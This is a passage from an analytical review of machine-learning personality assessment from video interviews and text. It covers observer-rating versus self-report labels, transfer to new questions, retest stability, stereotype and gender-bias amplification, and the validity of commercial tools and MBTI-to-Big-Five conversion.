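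Of the 260 possible links between the 52 word categories and five traits, only 20 were statistically significant for both self-reports and observers' ratings. Koutsoumpis and colleagues call these links the "kernel of truth". The number depends partly on sample size, because a real but weak link may not reach significance in a small sample. But a model trained on observers' ratings is likely to rely on many word categories that have no established connection with how people describe themselves.

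The difference follows from how people produce the two labels. Let *C* stand for everything a model can detect in a recording. The best possible prediction of a self-report *S* is the average self-report of people whose recordings have the same *C*, so

highest possible correlation with *S* = √(variance of these averages / variance of *S*)

If behaviour in the recordings accounts for 10% of the variance in self-reports, no model's predictions from those recordings can correlate with the self-reports above 0.32, even if the questionnaire is perfectly reliable. Strangers base their ratings on the recording alone, so if a model can detect everything they responded to, only the random error in their ratings limits its accuracy. With the average reliability of 0.67 in the mock interviews, the highest possible correlation would be 0.82.

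Language models trained on neither kind of label also seem to judge people much as observers do. In Peters and Matz's Facebook sample, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores correlated with friends' ratings at 0.27 and 0.28 on average. For conscientiousness, the models and the friends agreed with each other more than either agreed with the person's self-ratings, though the sample is too small to establish this for a single trait.

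### New questions and second interviews

Some companies that sell automated interviews let clients write their own questions, even though the models were trained on answers to different questions. To test whether this works, Hickman and colleagues applied the models from each sample to the other two. The average correlation was 0.37 for models trained on ratings, slightly below the original 0.40. For models trained on self-reports, it fell to about 0.07.

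Results for some traits changed more than the averages did. Extraversion hardly changed, at 0.64. Among the models trained on students who answered general questions, the agreeableness model fell from 0.44 on its own sample to 0.28 on the others, while the conscientiousness model rose from 0.41 to 0.52. A company that tests only its extraversion model on new questions could therefore overestimate how well its other models work on them.

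The team also had 99 other students do the same interview twice, about 16 days apart on average. The middle two columns below show how well one model's scores from the two interviews agreed. The last two show how well a model's score from one interview agreed with the score that a model trained on a different sample gave the other interview.

| Trait | Same model, self-reports | Same model, ratings | Different models, self-reports | Different models, ratings |
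|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Agreeableness | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Emotional stability | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Openness | 0.32 | 0.52 | −0.03 | 0.31 |

Averaged over the five traits, models trained on self-reports were about as stable (0.46) as those trained on ratings (0.50). These averages obscure a large difference on extraversion, shown in the last two columns. Three extraversion models trained on self-reports from different samples gave the same students almost unrelated scores, while the three trained on ratings largely agreed.

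Emotional stability is the exception. The self-report models gave the most stable scores for this trait, yet in new samples their predictions correlated with people's self-reports at only 0.10. This may be because the models partly detected gender. Pitch is fairly stable from week to week, and women tend to report more neuroticism than men, so a model that relied on pitch would give stable scores that reveal little about differences in emotional stability among women or among men.

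### Real traits or shared stereotypes

Models trained on ratings may score higher because they are better at copying raters' prejudices. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that consistent results across samples could reflect stereotypes about appearance and common ideas about what a behaviour means. In all three of their samples, louder and faster speech, more words and more variation in smiling raised predicted extraversion. Words such as "help" and "love" raised predicted agreeableness. These cues make sense, but they would be just as likely to appear if raters shared a mistaken idea of what agreeable people say.

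A better test compares the labels with something outside the interview. The students reported their grades and scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests. Conscientious people tend to get better grades because they keep working, whereas admission tests depend more on ability. The table gives the average correlations between conscientiousness and these outcomes in the two student samples. The models in the last row learned from ratings of people in a different sample.

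| Source of conscientiousness score | High school grades | College grades | SAT verbal | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Raters | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Models trained on ratings | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The self-reports come closest to the expected pattern. The raters' scores were more closely related to the test results than to high school grades, which suggests that the raters partly mistook articulate students for organised ones. The models appear to have learned the same error, since all three conscientiousness models gave higher scores to people who said more and used a larger share of long words.

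These correlations are small, and they may slightly favour the self-reports because the students supplied both their grades and their questionnaire answers. The ratings predicted college grades about as well as the questionnaires did. But the models' scores were almost unrelated to college grades, which were the study's closest measure of performance at work.

Hickman and colleagues are more positive about the outcomes because the models' scores predicted some of them even after accounting for both self-reports and ratings. But the largest gain was for SAT maths, where the models explained another 6 to 7 percentage points of the variance in one sample and an only marginally significant 4 in the other. The gain for high school grades was 2 to 3 points. Students with higher predicted agreeableness tended to have lower maths scores. If the women in the sample had lower maths scores on average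 and came across as more agreeable, a model that picked up gender from voices or words could produce that result without measuring personality. The analysis did not adjust for gender.

*Beyond traditional interviews* provides direct evidence of differences between groups. Its tests for bias by age, gender and attractiveness found that the models often exaggerated gender differences in favour of women. This can happen even when a model reproduces the average difference exactly. Suppose women's ratings are 0.20 standard deviations higher than men's, and the model can tell men and women apart from their voices. The predictions will have the same average gap in points, but they will be less spread out than the ratings, because a cautious model keeps its guesses near the mean. For a well-calibrated model whose predictions correlate with the labels at *r*,

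gap in predictions = gap in labels / *r*

with both gaps in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.57, a gap of 0.20 becomes 0.35. With a correlation of 0.35, it becomes 0.57. An employer who invites the highest-scoring tenth of applicants would therefore see a larger gender imbalance from the model than from the raters. By this calculation, a weak model trained on self-reports could exaggerate a gap even more than one trained on ratings.

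Hickman and colleagues note that face-analysis software tends to be less accurate for people with darker skin, and that a disability can affect speech, movement or expressions. Comparing average scores between groups wouldn't show whether the scores are less accurate for one group.

All the interview studies used volunteers, and none followed them into a job. Many of the students Hickman and colleagues studied took the exercise seriously and recorded their answers several times, but no job offer was at stake. Real applicants have more reason to work out how to raise their scores. Talking for longer might be enough, since a higher word count raised the scores for both extraversion and conscientiousness. Hickman and colleagues say that nobody knows whether people can fake these assessments.

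Developers could train a model on later job performance instead of personality labels. This would give employers a more relevant prediction, but supervisors usually provide the performance ratings. If they favour one group, the model will learn to score that group higher too.

### Overlapping traits and unfamiliar texts

A model may predict each trait fairly well but not reproduce how the traits relate to one another. In questionnaires, two Big Five traits often correlate at 0.2 and occasionally at 0.3. Novikov and colleagues found two studies that reported these correlations for both self-reports and predictions, and the predicted traits correlated more strongly. In another study, a ready-made tool scored software developers on all five traits, but the scores overlapped so much that two underlying dimensions accounted for 72% of their variation.

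The overlap makes it risky to assume that a predicted trait will have the same consequences as the real one. If self-reports and predictions correlate at *r*, their correlations with some third variable, such as job satisfaction, can differ by as much as

√(2(1 − *r*))

If self-reported and predicted scores correlate at *r* = 0.50, their correlations with a third variable can differ by as much as 1. For example, self-reported extraversion could correlate with job satisfaction at 0.50 and predicted extraversion at −0.50. Real differences are usually much smaller. Novikov and colleagues cite a review of pairs of measures that correlated at 0.30, in which the difference was below 0.10 in 45% of cases. In the other 55%, it was 0.10 or more, which is a large difference given that personality's correlations with school grades are often only about 0.2.

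Researchers seldom check such relationships. Novikov and colleagues found only one study that measured both the retest reliability of predicted traits and their links with other characteristics in the usual way, and it used brain recordings rather than text or video. The predicted traits did worse than self-reports on both measures. In another study, two personality researchers marked the passages they considered most revealing. Their choices matched the model's for openness and agreeableness, but for the other three traits the match was no better than chance. The model may have used valid clues that experts overlook, or accidental patterns in the data.

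Models also lose accuracy when the kind of text changes. Novikov and colleagues describe an experiment with Facebook posts and transcribed speech in which accuracy fell from 67% to 60% on one dataset and from 61% to 53% on the other when the model was trained on the other source. Akrami and colleagues changed the label as well. They trained a model on forum posts rated by psychology students and tested it on two text collections with self-reports. For every trait, the predictions were worse than guessing the average. This design can't separate the effect of the new texts from that of the new labels, but developers also change both when they use a model trained on strangers' ratings to predict questionnaire scores.

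Commercial tools have the same problem. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019), in *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, tested IBM's Watson Personality Insights, which infers personality from text, on what people said in video interviews. Its agreeableness scores agreed only weakly with self-ratings and observers' ratings, and its openness scores agreed only weakly with self-ratings. They found no evidence of validity for extraversion or conscientiousness, and the correlations for neuroticism were the opposite of what they expected. Hickman and colleagues reported in a later paper that the tool's models were trained on Twitter data. Validity evidently falls far more when a model moves from tweets to interviews than when it moves from one set of interview questions to another.

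### From MBTI types to Big Five scores

Mined MBTI types are easy to collect, so a model that could turn them into Big Five predictions would be useful. Gjurković and colleagues tested this on PANDORA's Reddit users. They trained four classifiers, one for each pair of letters, on comments by people who had published only an MBTI type. They then applied the classifiers to the 393 people who had published both a type and Big Five scores, and used the results to learn to convert the four predicted letters into five trait scores. They tested the conversion on the roughly 1,200 people who had published only Big Five scores.

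The columns for predicted letters show the correlation between each trait and its closest letter. The last column shows how well the final prediction matched the trait.

| Big Five trait | Closest predicted letter | People with both labels | People with Big Five scores only | Final prediction, Big Five scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Introverted | −0.52 | −0.26 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | Thinking | −0.41 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
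| Conscientiousness | Perceiving | −0.42 | −0.41 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | Thinking | −0.23 | −0.17 | 0.16 |
| Openness | Intuitive | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The −0.41 for people with only Big Five scores is probably a misprint, because the final conscientiousness prediction should depend mainly on the same letter, yet it reached only 0.24.

For extraversion and openness, the correlations fell by about half among people who had not published a type. People who had published both labels were more like those in the training data, and many took part in the same MBTI forums. The classifiers may have learned how introverts write on those forums, which helps less with introverts who have never visited one. The lower correlations therefore better indicate how a model trained on mined types would perform on other people.

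Some predictions also correlated more strongly with another trait than with the one they were meant to measure. Predicted openness correlated at 0.21 with people's extraversion scores but at only 0.15 with their openness scores. Predicted neuroticism correlated at 0.23 with agreeableness and at 0.16 with neuroticism, probably because no MBTI letter measures neuroticism and the model had to rely on the thinking and feeling letters.
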